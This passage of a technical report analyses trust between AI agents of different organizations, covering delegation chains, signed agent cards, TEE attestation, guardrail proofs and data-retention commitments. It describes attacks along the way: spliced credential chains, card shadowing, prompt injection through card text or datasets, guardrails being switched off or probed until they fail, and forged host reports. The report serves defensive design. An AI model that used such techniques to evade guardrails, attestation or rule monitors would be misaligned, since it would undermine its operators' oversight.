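2. The lower scope is a subset of the upper one. It is, since the department only dropped `translate`.
3. Both links are valid on 27 May.
4. Neither issuer has revoked its link.
5. The last link names the same agent that proved its identity.

The chain passes. If the lower scope were `data-read` and `data-write` instead, the department's signature and the dates would still be valid, but the second check would fail because the department never had `data-write` to give. Somoza allows publisher.com to rely on whatever part still verifies, which here would be `data-read`. Rejecting the whole chain seems wiser, because a department that grants permissions it doesn't have may have lost control of its key.

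The chain printed in Somoza's draft would also fail this check. The upper link grants `agent.deploy` and `agent.delegate`, but the lower one grants `data-read` and two tasks, none of which are in the upper link. Presumably `agent.delegate` lets the department grant other permissions, but the draft has no rule for this. Such a rule would also need to limit which permissions the department can grant, or it could grant anything.

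More seriously, none of the five checks requires each link's issuer to be the subject of the previous link. ATN's documents are meant for publication, so an attacker can copy research.org's genuine grant to its department. The attacker can then add a second link from their own organization to their own agent, with the scope `data-read`, and sign it with their own published key. All five checks pass because both signatures verify, the scope is a subset, the dates are valid, neither link has been revoked, and the last link names the calling agent. Yet the department never authorized that agent. Publisher.com should therefore also check that the issuer of each link after the first is the previous link's subject, and that the top issuer is an authority it accepts for research.org.

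These extra checks take little time. Wei and Xiong cite test results for cA2A, which adds narrowing credentials to A2A. In tests on 5,400 generated chains, cA2A rejected links spliced in from other chains and took about 0.22 milliseconds to check each link.

Somoza makes the revocation check optional. If publisher.com skips it and the department withdraws its grant in May, the agent can keep using the grant until August. A builder should either require the check or issue grants that last only hours. InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, has stricter rules. Revoking an agent's identity card also revokes the cards of every agent below it. No child can outlast its parent, and the chain has a maximum depth. A child must also stay in its parent's customer account, so research.org's agent couldn't delegate to an agent at publisher.com.

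### What attenuation guarantees

Wei and Xiong prove that a properly checked chain can't amplify authority. They count a new grant as narrower than its parent when

C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ

where the marks denote the new grant. C is the set of effects it permits, and O is the set of obligations the agent must meet first, such as getting a review. X restricts which sources may fill in details the grant leaves open, and Δ holds the validity conditions, such as an expiry date or a budget. A new grant can drop permissions and add conditions, but not the reverse. Since these relations carry over from link to link, the last grant always lies within the first. A checkpoint that tests every call against the last grant therefore never permits anything outside the first one.

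This assumes that the credential contains the limits themselves, but ATN's chain contains only names for them. A scope such as `data-read` has no list of datasets, no spending ceiling and no hash of a definition, so the chain has the same ambiguity that Somoza removed from the manifest. If the department meant to authorize reading public data only, it could not record that limit in its grant.

Attenuation also doesn't limit totals. Suppose research.org's agent may spend 30 cents and gives each of two subagents permission to spend 30 cents. Neither grant exceeds the agent's own limit, but together the subagents can spend 60 cents. To prevent this, the agents need a shared account from which each one reserves money before spending it. The account must not reserve the same money twice, even when two agents make requests at the same moment.

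InterSAGE applies attenuation from the agent's creation onward. The developer declares the permissions the software could need, and the operator selects a subset. The registry checks the selection and signs it into the agent's identity card as S_max. When two agents meet, the session gets only

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_max of A ∩ S_max of B)

where S_policy is what the responder's own access policy allows this caller. Zou and colleagues write that a misconfigured policy "can never grant unauthorized capabilities".

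Suppose the developer declares read, list, search and write, and research.org keeps read, list and search as its agent's maximum. Publisher.com's agent has a maximum of read and list, so the two maximums have read and list in common. Publisher.com wants strangers to list datasets but not read them, so its policy should contain only "list". If an administrator types a wildcard by mistake, the policy allows everything. The stranger still can't write, as Zou and colleagues promise, but it can now read every dataset publisher.com's agent serves, which publisher.com wanted to prevent.

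So the claim holds only if "unauthorized" means outside the signed maximum. That maximum has to cover every job the agent will ever do, so it will usually be much wider than any one session needs, and most of the everyday limits have to come from the policy. The policy also determines which developers and operators are accepted, and an error there could admit a caller that publisher.com meant to turn away.

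If research.org carelessly leaves "write" in its selection, the registry still signs the selection because it is a subset of what the developer declared. Zou and colleagues assume that the registry is honest and that nobody has compromised the component that holds the agent's key. They treat as out of scope the case where an agent is tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions. Signed limits are still useful because they cap the damage from a bad policy, but the cap only helps if publisher.com keeps its own agent's maximum small.

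### What a signed Agent Card shows

Clients read A2A's Agent Card, the most widely known format, earlier in the process, before they send any work. An agent publishes the card at a fixed address. The required fields listed in specification.website's *A2A agent cards* include a name, a description, endpoints and a list of skills. The `capabilities` field covers protocol features such as streaming, not permissions.

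Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign an agent card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol, describes the main steps.

1. The server converts the card to canonical JSON. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order, which would change the signature, so a standard called RFC 8785 fixes the order and formatting. A2A has its own rule for leaving out fields that hold default values, and both sides have to apply it identically.
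2. The server signs the result as a JWS and adds the signature to the card. The signature's header names the algorithm and the key, and can include an address where the public key is available.
3. The client converts the card it received in the same way, finds the key and checks the signature.

The key address in the header poses the same risk as an issuer named in a token, so the client needs its own rule for which keys it accepts. According to AG2's *Card Signing* documentation, developers using this open-source agent framework supply both a function that finds the key and a list of permitted algorithms.

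According to the vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, signing a card is optional, but clients should verify any signature they find. A client that only does this gains little protection, because an attacker can delete the signature. AG2 blocks this attack by rejecting every unsigned card once a developer turns verification on, but the client then cannot work with agents whose operators never signed their cards.

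Verification is still worth turning on because it can catch shadowing, an attack Ghumare describes in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for sending work. Checking the signature against a known key exposes the change, even if the client got the card from a cache or a registry. During a key change, the server can sign with both the old and new keys, since AG2 accepts a card if any one signature is valid.

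If research.org verifies publisher.com's card, it learns that the holder of an accepted key signed the card's text. It still has to decide whether it trusts the organization behind the key. The skills in the card are only names, descriptions, tags and examples, and A2A gives them no formal meaning. The card has no expiry date, so an old one keeps verifying for as long as the client accepts its key. The card also doesn't limit the authority that one agent passes to another, as Wei and Xiong note. Since the descriptions may go straight into the client's language model, a properly signed card can contain text written to hijack that model. Ghumare advises treating the card as untrusted input.

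### Showing less, and to fewer parties

A public card shows competitors and attackers everything an agent offers. A2A's simplest remedy is to keep the public card brief and put further details on an extended card, which the server shows only to authenticated callers.

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired on 1 September 2026, proposes finer control through selective disclosure. The issuer, an agent registry, signs a card in which hashes replace some fields. To make each hash, it joins a random value, called a salt, to the field's name and contents and hashes the result. To reveal a hidden field, the agent sends the salt, name and contents along with the card. The recipient computes the hash and checks that it appears in the signed card. Without the salt, a recipient can't uncover a hidden field by hashing guesses.

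A builder shouldn't copy the draft's examples. Most of them use the same salt for every field, so an agent that reveals one field lets the recipient test guesses about the others. The draft also has the issuer hash the encoded text and the verifier hash the decoded text, so the hashes would never match. Under RFC 9901, the underlying standard for selectively disclosed JWTs (SD-JWTs), both hash the encoded text.

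The scheme hides less than Nandakumar and Jennings suggest. They write that nobody can link an agent's appearances in different contexts, but publishers could still do so by matching their logs, because every card openly shows the agent's name, its public key and an identifier that must stay the same each time the registry issues a new card. The scheme also uses a single hash for the whole skills list, so the agent has to reveal all its skills or none.

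Selective disclosure suits lists of abilities, where hiding an entry only makes the agent look less capable. Limits and refusals should always be visible. If research.org's agent could hide the line that forbids outside calls, publisher.com would see a broader permission than research.org granted.

Even with some fields hidden, publisher.com could present the research agent's signed statements to another publisher. *Audience restriction* prevents this by naming the intended recipient inside each signed statement, so any other recipient must reject it.

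In Nandakumar and Jennings' design, the agent itself names the recipient by signing a short token that contains publisher.com's name, the time, and a hash of the card with the fields it chose to reveal. Publisher.com rejects the token if the name is wrong, the hash doesn't match, or the token is more than five minutes old. A nonce is optional, but publisher.com should require one to stop replays within those five minutes.

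Rodriguez has the agent's organization name the recipient instead, so the agent can't use a statement written for publisher.com elsewhere. Research.org then has to issue a separate statement for each partner. Rodriguez therefore recommends naming the recipient for things like financial approvals and sensitive data, but leaving it out for routine public services, which makes the statement valid anywhere. Rodriguez's verification steps don't require the caller to prove that it holds a key, so somebody who copies a statement addressed to publisher.com can present it there unless publisher.com also requires a proof of identity such as the WIMSE proof token.

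## Producing evidence of security posture

If an attacker rewrote the research agent's system prompt, the agent's name, certificate and chain of grants would still pass publisher.com's checks. To detect the change, publisher.com needs measurements of what research.org is currently running.

Somoza puts these in a signed document called a Provenance Attestation, with three optional parts. The first records how a build service produced the software, the second identifies the model and gives a hash of the system prompt, and the third holds evidence from the running system and the address of a verifier. Somoza ranks an agent that publishes only the build record above one that publishes nothing and below one that publishes everything. This ranking is too crude to base a decision on, since an agent with a perfect build record and no runtime evidence might be running different software. The format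 also has no field for the agent's tools or its guardrails, which are filters that check the agent's inputs and outputs.

### What a matching hash proves

The build record relies on two existing specifications. In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps that produced a piece of software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build service should record, including the source code it started from. The signed statement also contains the hash of the finished package, so a package altered after the build no longer matches it. This check does not detect malicious code added to the source before the build, because the service compiles that code and signs an accurate record of the build.

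A match on any other component has similar limits.

| Component | Who can measure it | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | The build service, then the machine that loads it | A named service built this package from named source code | Whether the source is safe |
| Model on the operator's own machines | The program that loads the weights | The weights are the approved ones | How the model behaves, and whether the operator added other weights on top |
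| Model behind another company's API | Only that company | Nothing, unless the company supplies a measurement | Which weights produced the answer |
| System prompt | The program that sends it to the model | The standing instructions are the approved text | Whether that text is harmless, and what else the model reads |
| Tools | The program that loads them | The tool's code is the approved code | What a remote service behind the tool does |
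| Guardrail | The program or processor that loads it | The approved filter is in place | How often the filter is wrong, and whether anything bypasses it |
| Host | The processor or a security chip | The machine started with known firmware and software | Flaws in those versions, and what happens to the machine afterwards |

The quality of the measurement also varies. In Nguyen and Husain's testbed for ATI, the check on the web-search tool compares its module and function names with the approved ones, so an attacker could edit the function, keep both names and still pass. Hashing the tool's code would catch the edit, but if the tool is only a few lines that call someone else's search service, the hash covers only those lines.

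Harmless changes to a system prompt can break the match. Many operators insert the date or the customer's name into the prompt, which changes the hash. Research.org would have to hash only the fixed part, and an attacker could then hide instructions in the part that varies.

### When the model belongs to someone else

Many operators, such as research.org, use a model through another company's API. They have no weights to hash, so they can only promise that they use a particular model. Somoza's draft accepts either a hash of the weights or a "version anchor", which it doesn't define, so publisher.com has to find out which one it has received.

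ATI has the same limit. Nguyen and Husain tested it with hosted models such as GPT-4o-mini, where the check can only compare the model named in the agent's configuration with the approved name. It can detect that somebody at research.org switched the agent to a cheaper model, but not that an API company is serving different weights under the same name.

Measuring the program that calls the API narrows the gap a little. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent inside an open-source program whose code fixes which APIs it calls and how. Such a program can use certificate pinning, accepting only a certificate its developers chose in advance, so the evidence shows that it would connect only to the real service. Jin and colleagues leave it to the party checking the evidence to decide whether to trust the company behind that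 service.

Research.org could produce better evidence by running a model with downloadable weights on protected hardware and having the program that loads the weights hash them. It could also use an API company that runs its model on protected hardware and passes the evidence to customers. The company could publish a hash of the weights without disclosing them. Publisher.com would then know when the model had changed, though not whether the new one was safer.

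### How a TEE produces evidence

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a program's memory out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's administrators. The processor controls access to the protected memory and in many designs also encrypts it, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026). Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine. Research.org could move its agent into a protected virtual machine without rewriting it, but a flaw anywhere in that machine's operating system could then expose the agent. None of these four technologies protects the memory of a graphics processor, where large models usually run, but Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that does.

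If research.org runs its agent in a TEE, it produces evidence for publisher.com as follows.

1. The processor loads the agent's program into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. Publisher.com sends a fresh nonce.
3. The program asks the processor for a report and supplies a small amount of data to go in it, such as a hash of the nonce and of the program's own public key.
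4. The processor puts the measurement, its firmware version and the program's data into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that the operating system can't read. A certificate from the manufacturer ties that key to a genuine chip.
5. A verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, checks that nobody has revoked them, and confirms the nonce. It then compares the measurement and firmware version with its reference values.
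6. The verifier signs a result and sends it to publisher.com, which decides what to do.

The public key lets the two sides tie the report to their connection. The same data field can also tie a report to one answer. Jin and colleagues have the program fill it with

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the request and r is the response. Anyone who has both can recompute d, and a changed response no longer matches. In their system the measured program is open source, so users can also work out the expected measurement for themselves.

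Step 1 covers only what the processor loads at the start, so it misses a system prompt that the agent fetches later. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a chain of measurements in a system called Omega. The processor measures a small monitor program, the monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform that will run the agents. The firmware and the platform are measured as they load, and the machine stops if a hash is wrong. A service inside the measured platform then hashes each agent's code, model and rules as it loads them, and later hashes the user's request and the result. Publisher.com could trust those later hashes because the chain that starts with the processor's measurement includes the code that took them.

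Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that a user who accepts Omega's evidence has a result from a genuine Omega system, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the reports from the processor and the graphics processor are sound.

### Sending the evidence or a ready-made result

A background check, in which a verifier appraises raw evidence on publisher.com's behalf, takes more work than the passport model, in which research.org presents a result it already has. The verifier needs code for each manufacturer's report format, current revocation lists, and reference values for software that publisher.com has never seen. A background check also takes away some of research.org's privacy. According to Sakurai, all the major TEEs expose a number unique to each processor, in the report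 or its accompanying certificates. Publishers who compared their logs could use this number to tell which requests came from the same machine.

A ready-made result can leave that number out, and can even look like an ordinary credential. Sakurai describes an earlier extension to SPIRE in which the SPIRE server appraises the TEE's evidence and then issues the program its usual certificate. This is convenient inside one company but much weaker between companies, because research.org runs the server and publisher.com must again trust research.org's word. Somoza's document can have the same problem. It names a verifier next to the evidence, but research.org writes the document and could name a verifier it controls.

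Speed doesn't settle the choice, because either check is short compared with a call to a language model. Sakurai's percentages imply that a standard check of TDX evidence on the local machine takes about 14 milliseconds, and that a check of SGX evidence through Microsoft's remote service takes about 120 milliseconds, including the network trip.

A result from an independent verifier is good enough for public datasets. For anything confidential, publisher.com should see the evidence itself, or at least a result that lists the processor model and firmware version, because a "pass" alone won't show whether research.org is using a processor that researchers have broken.

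The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardized in 2025 as RFC 9711, is a common format for both kinds of message. It is a signed token, either a JWT or a more compact binary equivalent, with standard names for the facts a verifier usually needs. These include the nonce, the hardware model, measurements of the software, and whether debugging is on. Debugging can let the host read protected memory. One token can contain separate sections for different parts of a machine, such as the processor and the graphics processor.

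Almost every field in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is optional, so two organizations that both support EAT may still be unable to use each other's tokens. They also need a shared profile, a document that specifies which fields are required and what they contain. RFC 9711 has no standard field for a system prompt or a list of tools, so a scheme for agents must define its own. The format also doesn't show how trustworthy the measuring component is. A valid EAT can contain a processor's report or a report that research.org's own server wrote about itself.

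### Reports signed by the agent's own host

ATI's released package uses EATs for reports of the second kind. The calling agent's own host writes the signed report that comes with each request. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the receiving organization can't detect a false report from a compromised host. An attacker who controls research.org's server can run the edited prompt and send publisher.com the hash of the old one, with a valid signature.

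Network access control has the same problem. A laptop has to report on its software updates and antivirus program before a company's network lets it connect. RFC 5209, the IETF's 2008 requirements for such systems, uses the term "lying endpoint" for a device that reports false information. An infected laptop may well report that it is healthy, because the malware can control the reporting program. Publisher.com is in a worse position than the company's network administrator, who can at least go and inspect the laptop.

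Host-signed reports still reveal when an employee deploys the wrong version, or when an attacker edits the database where research.org keeps its prompts but doesn't control the server that hashes them. They also cost very little because the host needs no special hardware. They may be enough for low-risk work between organizations that already trust each other's administrators.

In the package, the receiving organization demands a report only if the caller's token contains the approved values, so publisher.com should refuse tokens that lack them. Otherwise research.org could avoid the check by leaving them out. Nguyen and Husain's experiments used different code from the package. Their testbed compared configurations without signatures, and it checked the agent that first received a request, not the caller. The experiments therefore show that this comparison catches changes, but they didn't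 test signed reports between organizations. Nguyen and Husain name TEEs and security chips as ways to strengthen the reports, but haven't built either into ATI.

### What Omega costs

Omega is the most fully measured TEE design for agents. It runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and runs the model on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. It separates the agents from the platform, and the platform from the monitor, using privilege levels that the processor enforces.

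Bodea and colleagues timed each stage of attestation, averaging over 100 runs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output of a task took about 0.2 seconds. If research.org did all of this after publisher.com's first message, publisher.com would wait about 26 seconds. But the platform, model and agent rarely change, so research.org can measure them in advance and reuse the reports. The wait for each task is then mainly the 0.2 seconds for attesting its input and output.

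Omega's protection slows the agents down. On WebArena, a set of realistic website tasks, each turn took 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers and 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines, not counting the time spent on measurements. This makes it hard to accept the paper's summary that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems. Omega was 5% to 20% faster per turn than the obvious alternative, a separate protected virtual machine for each agent, and used about a tenth of the memory.

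Bodea and colleagues ran these tests without the privilege levels, which the prototype lacks, and without the trusted boot process. They estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03%. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the finished system keeps one agent out of another's memory. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or other indirect signs.

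Omega suits research.org and publisher.com less well than it suits one company with many agents. Its agents exchange messages three to seven times faster than the alternatives because they share memory on one machine. Two organizations that each keep their own machines lose that advantage, and each has to check the other's platform. If research.org's agent passes part of the work to an agent on a third machine, publisher.com needs evidence about that machine too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists evidence for such chains of agents among the open problems. The survey examines seven systems in depth, including Omega, and finds no established framework that protects agents from end to end.

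### Attesting that a guardrail ran

An operator can advertise a guardrail and then switch it off to save money. To address this, Jin and colleagues propose proof-of-guardrail, which runs an open-source wrapper program containing the guardrail inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment on Amazon's servers. After Amazon's system has measured the wrapper, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent and passes everything the agent receives and produces through the guardrail. The user gets evidence that the guardrail ran but never sees the agent's system prompt.

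Since nobody measures the agent itself, the wrapper has to confine it. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might switch the guardrail off after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompt text, not code, from the developer.

They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and simulated three kinds of cheating by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the evidence in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected the change in every trial. The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing the evidence added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory. The extra 18 cents an hour is little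 for an organization that sells data.

The evidence also depends on Amazon, which measures the code and holds the signing key in this setup, so users have to trust it. One of the two guardrails tested, Llama Guard 3, is a language model that Jin and colleagues reached through an outside API. The evidence shows that the wrapper requested a safety verdict and applied the reply, but the company behind the API could have used a different model to produce that reply. Research.org could remove that doubt by also running the guardrail model on protected hardware, at a higher cost.

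### Attacks on the hardware

Hardware evidence can be trusted only if nobody can extract the processor's attestation key. In 2025, academic researchers showed that extraction is possible. They published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which require attaching a device to the machine's memory. According to Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two affect its third-generation Xeon server processors, and the last affects newer ones, up to the Xeon 6. TEE.fail also works against AMD's processors, and the equipment costs under $1,000.

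These attacks let someone with physical access to a machine read data that its TEE is supposed to keep secret. They may also let the attacker steal the attestation key and sign reports for programs that aren't running in a TEE. TEE.fail took keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to pass attestation for Nvidia's confidential mode while running the work unprotected. For publisher.com, the stolen key is the more serious problem, because an attacker with a key from one compromised machine anywhere can sign reports about any program, and a verifier will accept them until the manufacturer revokes the key.

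The need for physical access somewhat reassures cloud customers, since few attackers can get into a large data centre. Publisher.com can't rely on this, because research.org, the party it is checking, may have the machine in its own office.

According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel also planned no new mitigations. Sakurai explains that a real fix requires changing how the hardware encrypts memory, because current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Intel updated its revocation lists to block fake reports from a demonstration program that the researchers had released, but a verifier using old copies of the lists will still accept those reports.

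Intel also proposes that verifiers check who owns the machine, noting that owners can show which platforms they control and so physically protect. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to AMD and Arm. The owner signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the verifier compares it with the number in the evidence. A key stolen from another machine fails this test, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's number. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator.

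An ownership statement helps if research.org rents its machine from a cloud company that publisher.com trusts to guard its buildings. If research.org keeps the machine in its own basement and signs the statement itself, the statement shows only that research.org has the physical access needed to attack it.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key. Publisher.com therefore needs an up-to-date list of the processor models it accepts.

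TEE evidence is still harder to forge than a host-signed report. An intruder with administrator rights on research.org's server can falsify a host-signed report with ordinary software, but needs a stolen attestation key or a flaw in the hardware or firmware to forge TEE evidence. The protection is strongest against a remote attacker when research.org is honest and the machine is in a well-guarded data centre, and weakest when research.org itself is dishonest and owns the machine.

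### Why an approved agent can still misbehave

Even perfect evidence shows only that research.org is running what somebody approved. Jin and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. In their tests on real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were safe. Their fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false answers. The evidence would be just as valid for the messages and answers these guardrails missed.

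Publishing the guardrail's code also helps dishonest developers. They can test wording on their own copy until some gets through, then present valid evidence with a harmful answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way. They propose that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice. This would help against careless developers, but a determined one could test wording on even the best guardrail.

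An honest operator's agent can also go wrong. If the research agent follows instructions hidden in a dataset, its model, prompt, tools and guardrail all still match their approved hashes, because the attack came in through the data. Nguyen and Husain say that ATI's attestation doesn't address such attacks.

Publisher.com can learn more from evidence about a component that limits the agent with fixed rules. Omega has such a component, which runs outside the language model's control and checks each tool call and each message to another agent. In one of Bodea and colleagues' examples, hidden text tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second. The evidence includes a hash of the rules, so a user can confirm which ones applied. Someone still has to test the rules before approving them. If the person writing the rules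 misspelled the name of the purchasing function in the part that counts purchases, the count would stay at zero and the agent could buy any number of guitars, even though the hash would match on every check.

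## Committing to how data will be handled

Publisher.com's offer required the research agent to keep no data afterwards. Breaking that term would do little harm while the datasets are public. But suppose publisher.com later offers a confidential collection of patient interviews on the same terms. It might then ask research.org to commit to six things:

- how long it keeps the interviews
- which regions it keeps them in
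- what it uses them for
- whether it trains models on them
- which people can read them
- whether it passes them to other agents or companies

Research.org may want similar commitments in return, because its requests can also contain private details. In x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web resources, each payment request includes the resource's address, a description and a reason. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that this text may include names or social security numbers. The text goes to the seller and then to a central service that settles the payment. Neither advertises a retention policy or typically has a data-processing agreement with the agent's operator.

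### What the existing formats can express

| Commitment | ATN draft | IATP's privacy contract, as documented |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | `persistence`: `none`, `session_only` or `durable` | `retention`, set to `EPHEMERAL` in the example |
| Location | `data_residency`: a list of regions | No field shown |
| Purpose | `purpose`: free text | No field shown |
| Use in training | No field | No field shown |
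| Human access | No field | No field shown |
| Passing data on | `external_calls` and `sub_invocations` | No field shown |

Neither format has a documented field for training or human access.

In IATP, a developer puts the privacy contract in the agent's manifest, which IATP publishes at a fixed web address. Agent OS's documentation for the package gives no deadline for deleting "ephemeral" data. The contract also affects IATP's trust score, so operators may be tempted to choose whichever value scores best. The sample manifest in Siddique's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, an article introducing the protocol, has no privacy contract, so a recipient has to decide what a missing one means. The safe assumption is that the operator has promised nothing.

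IATP also logs every transaction, which can conflict with a promise to keep nothing. The protocol is now part of a Microsoft toolkit for governing agents, and Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* requires tamper-evident audit logs. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so removing an entry breaks the chain. If the entries contained interview text, research.org could not keep its promise without breaking the chain. It can avoid this by logging which dataset the agent read, not what the dataset contained.

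ATN's fields are more precise, and the draft has rules for combining two agents' terms. For `persistence`, the stricter value applies. For `data_residency`, only regions on both lists remain, and the permission is removed if the lists don't overlap. If publisher.com allows the US and EU while research.org lists the EU and Asia-Pacific, the interviews must stay in the EU. The draft has no rule for when only one agent lists regions. Publisher.com should treat a missing list as a refusal to commit, not as agreement to its own list.

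Somoza defines the `persistence` value `none` as keeping no state beyond a single request, so the research agent would have to forget the first interview before asking for the second. An agent that compares interviews needs `session_only`. The draft doesn't specify whether "state" includes a summary, which research.org presumably wants to keep.

An agent that declares `durable` must disclose its retention policy in the permission's formal definition. But if research.org's definition has a limit of 30 days and publisher.com's has 90, the hashes won't match and the permission disappears. Making the number of days a separate condition would work better, because software could then pick the shorter period, as it already picks the lower of two rate limits.

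ATN doesn't compare purposes. Research.org writes `academic_research_summarization` in its request and publisher.com's offer repeats it, which at least records what research.org said it would do. The commercial tool described in Waxell's *Privacy Policy* compares purposes, but only as exact text, so "research" and "academic research" don't match. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* lists the lack of a universal purpose declaration as a gap in Microsoft's toolkit, which spreads purposes across model descriptions, policy rules and credentials.

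The ban on outside calls in publisher.com's offer could prevent research.org's agent from summarizing the interviews if it uses a model through another company's API, because it would have to send the interviews to that company. The draft bans calls outside "the agent's own scope" but doesn't specify whether the agent's model is within that scope. The two organizations should choose `listed_only` and name the model's host.

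A builder can add the missing commitments because Somoza allows a permission's formal definition to include its own conditions. The definition of `data-read` could add one condition for training and another for human access, along with rules for combining them. The human-access condition should account for approvals, because ATN lets either side require a person to approve a task, and that person may need to see some of the data.

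Other projects have vocabulary worth borrowing. LimeCloud's *Redaction and Retention* attaches duties to classes of data, such as personal or payment data. A duty can require the operator to mask or withhold the data, and can apply specifically to model calls or handoffs to other agents. Kadaboina's *Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol* adds a link from an A2A Agent Card to a versioned, machine-readable usage policy.

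Any definition of retention also has to cover everywhere an agent can keep data. Forough and colleagues list the text the model is currently processing, searchable document stores, records of past sessions, and the weights of a fine-tuned model. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the data from these places. IETF's *Agent Persistent State Profile* (2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a "forgetting policy" for deleting stored state by age, after a particular event, or in response to a legal request. Stored state, as the draft defines it, includes caches and audit logs.

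A retention setting may have no effect on what the software does. Waxell's tool has default retention periods, including 30 days for personal data, but only records them as labels and doesn't enforce deletion.

### Which promises have technical support

| Commitment | Strongest technical support | What remains a matter of contract, audit or law |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A TEE running published code that stores nothing | Anything that leaves the TEE |
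| Location | A cloud company's signed statement of a machine's region | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Purpose | Limits on which data and tools the agent can use | What people do with the results |
| Use in training | The same TEE, since nothing remains to train on | Any data or output kept outside it |
| Human access | A TEE whose code gives administrators no way in | Who reads the output |
| Passing data on | A filter on the agent's outgoing traffic | What the next recipient does |

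Retention has the best support. Suppose research.org promises to store none of the interviews after the session. It could support that promise as follows.

1. Research.org publishes the source code of the program that will receive the interviews, with build instructions that let anyone reproduce its hash.
2. Publisher.com, or a reviewer it trusts, confirms that the program writes nothing to disk and has no way to send the interviews elsewhere.
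3. Research.org runs the program in a TEE, and publisher.com checks that the hash in the evidence matches the one for the reviewed code.
4. Publisher.com encrypts the interviews with a key that the evidence ties to that program, so that a proxy or administrator at research.org can't read them on the way in.
5. When the session ends, the program deletes its working data and stops.

Unless someone has broken the hardware or the reviewer missed something, publisher.com now has good reason to believe that the program kept nothing. The code has to be published, because a hash of secret code would show only that the program hadn't changed.

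The evidence covers only what happens inside the TEE. Forough and colleagues place external storage, document-retrieval systems and outside tools wholly or partly outside the protected boundary. A hosted model is usually outside it too, even if its provider offers "zero data retention". According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the platform's caching can hold inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours. By default, some Gemini models also write data computed from the inputs to durable storage when the memory cache is full. Google states that it never uses the in-memory cache to train models. But even if research.org's program stored nothing, its model provider could still hold the interviews the next morning. To avoid this, research.org would have to turn off the caching or run the model on its own protected hardware.

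The summary also has to leave the TEE, and it could quote the interviews at length. Research.org can limit the summary's size and have the program block long passages copied word for word, but this filter wouldn't catch a close paraphrase. The evidence can therefore support a promise something like "only a short summary leaves this program", which is narrower than "we keep nothing".

### How Apple's servers prove what they run

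Apple has deployed a system of this kind, called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024), the company publishes the measurements of every production software release in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and makes the software available for researchers to inspect.

Before sending a request, the phone checks signed measurements from the servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running a software release listed in the log can read it. The server software deletes the request after answering. Administrators cannot log in remotely, and the software can send out only the types of logs and metrics that Apple defined in advance. Each restart discards the encryption keys for the server's data storage. These measures support commitments on retention and human access, and they leave Apple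 no stored requests to train on.

Only the phone checks the other side's software. The server accepts a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user. One-way checking is enough here because the private data starts on the phone and the server returns only an answer. Publisher.com is in the phone's position when it sends the interviews. But if research.org's questions are also confidential, research.org needs the same kind of evidence about publisher.com's system.

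Two organizations would also find the arrangement harder to set up than Apple did, because Apple makes the server chips, the server software and the phone that checks them. Publisher.com and research.org would first have to agree on which chip makers and software releases to accept. A reviewer also has far more behavior to rule out when a research agent chooses among many tools.

### Promises about location and use

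Location has weaker support because a processor can't measure which country it is in. The Entity Attestation Token format has an optional location field, but a server in a data centre generally has to get its coordinates from its operator.

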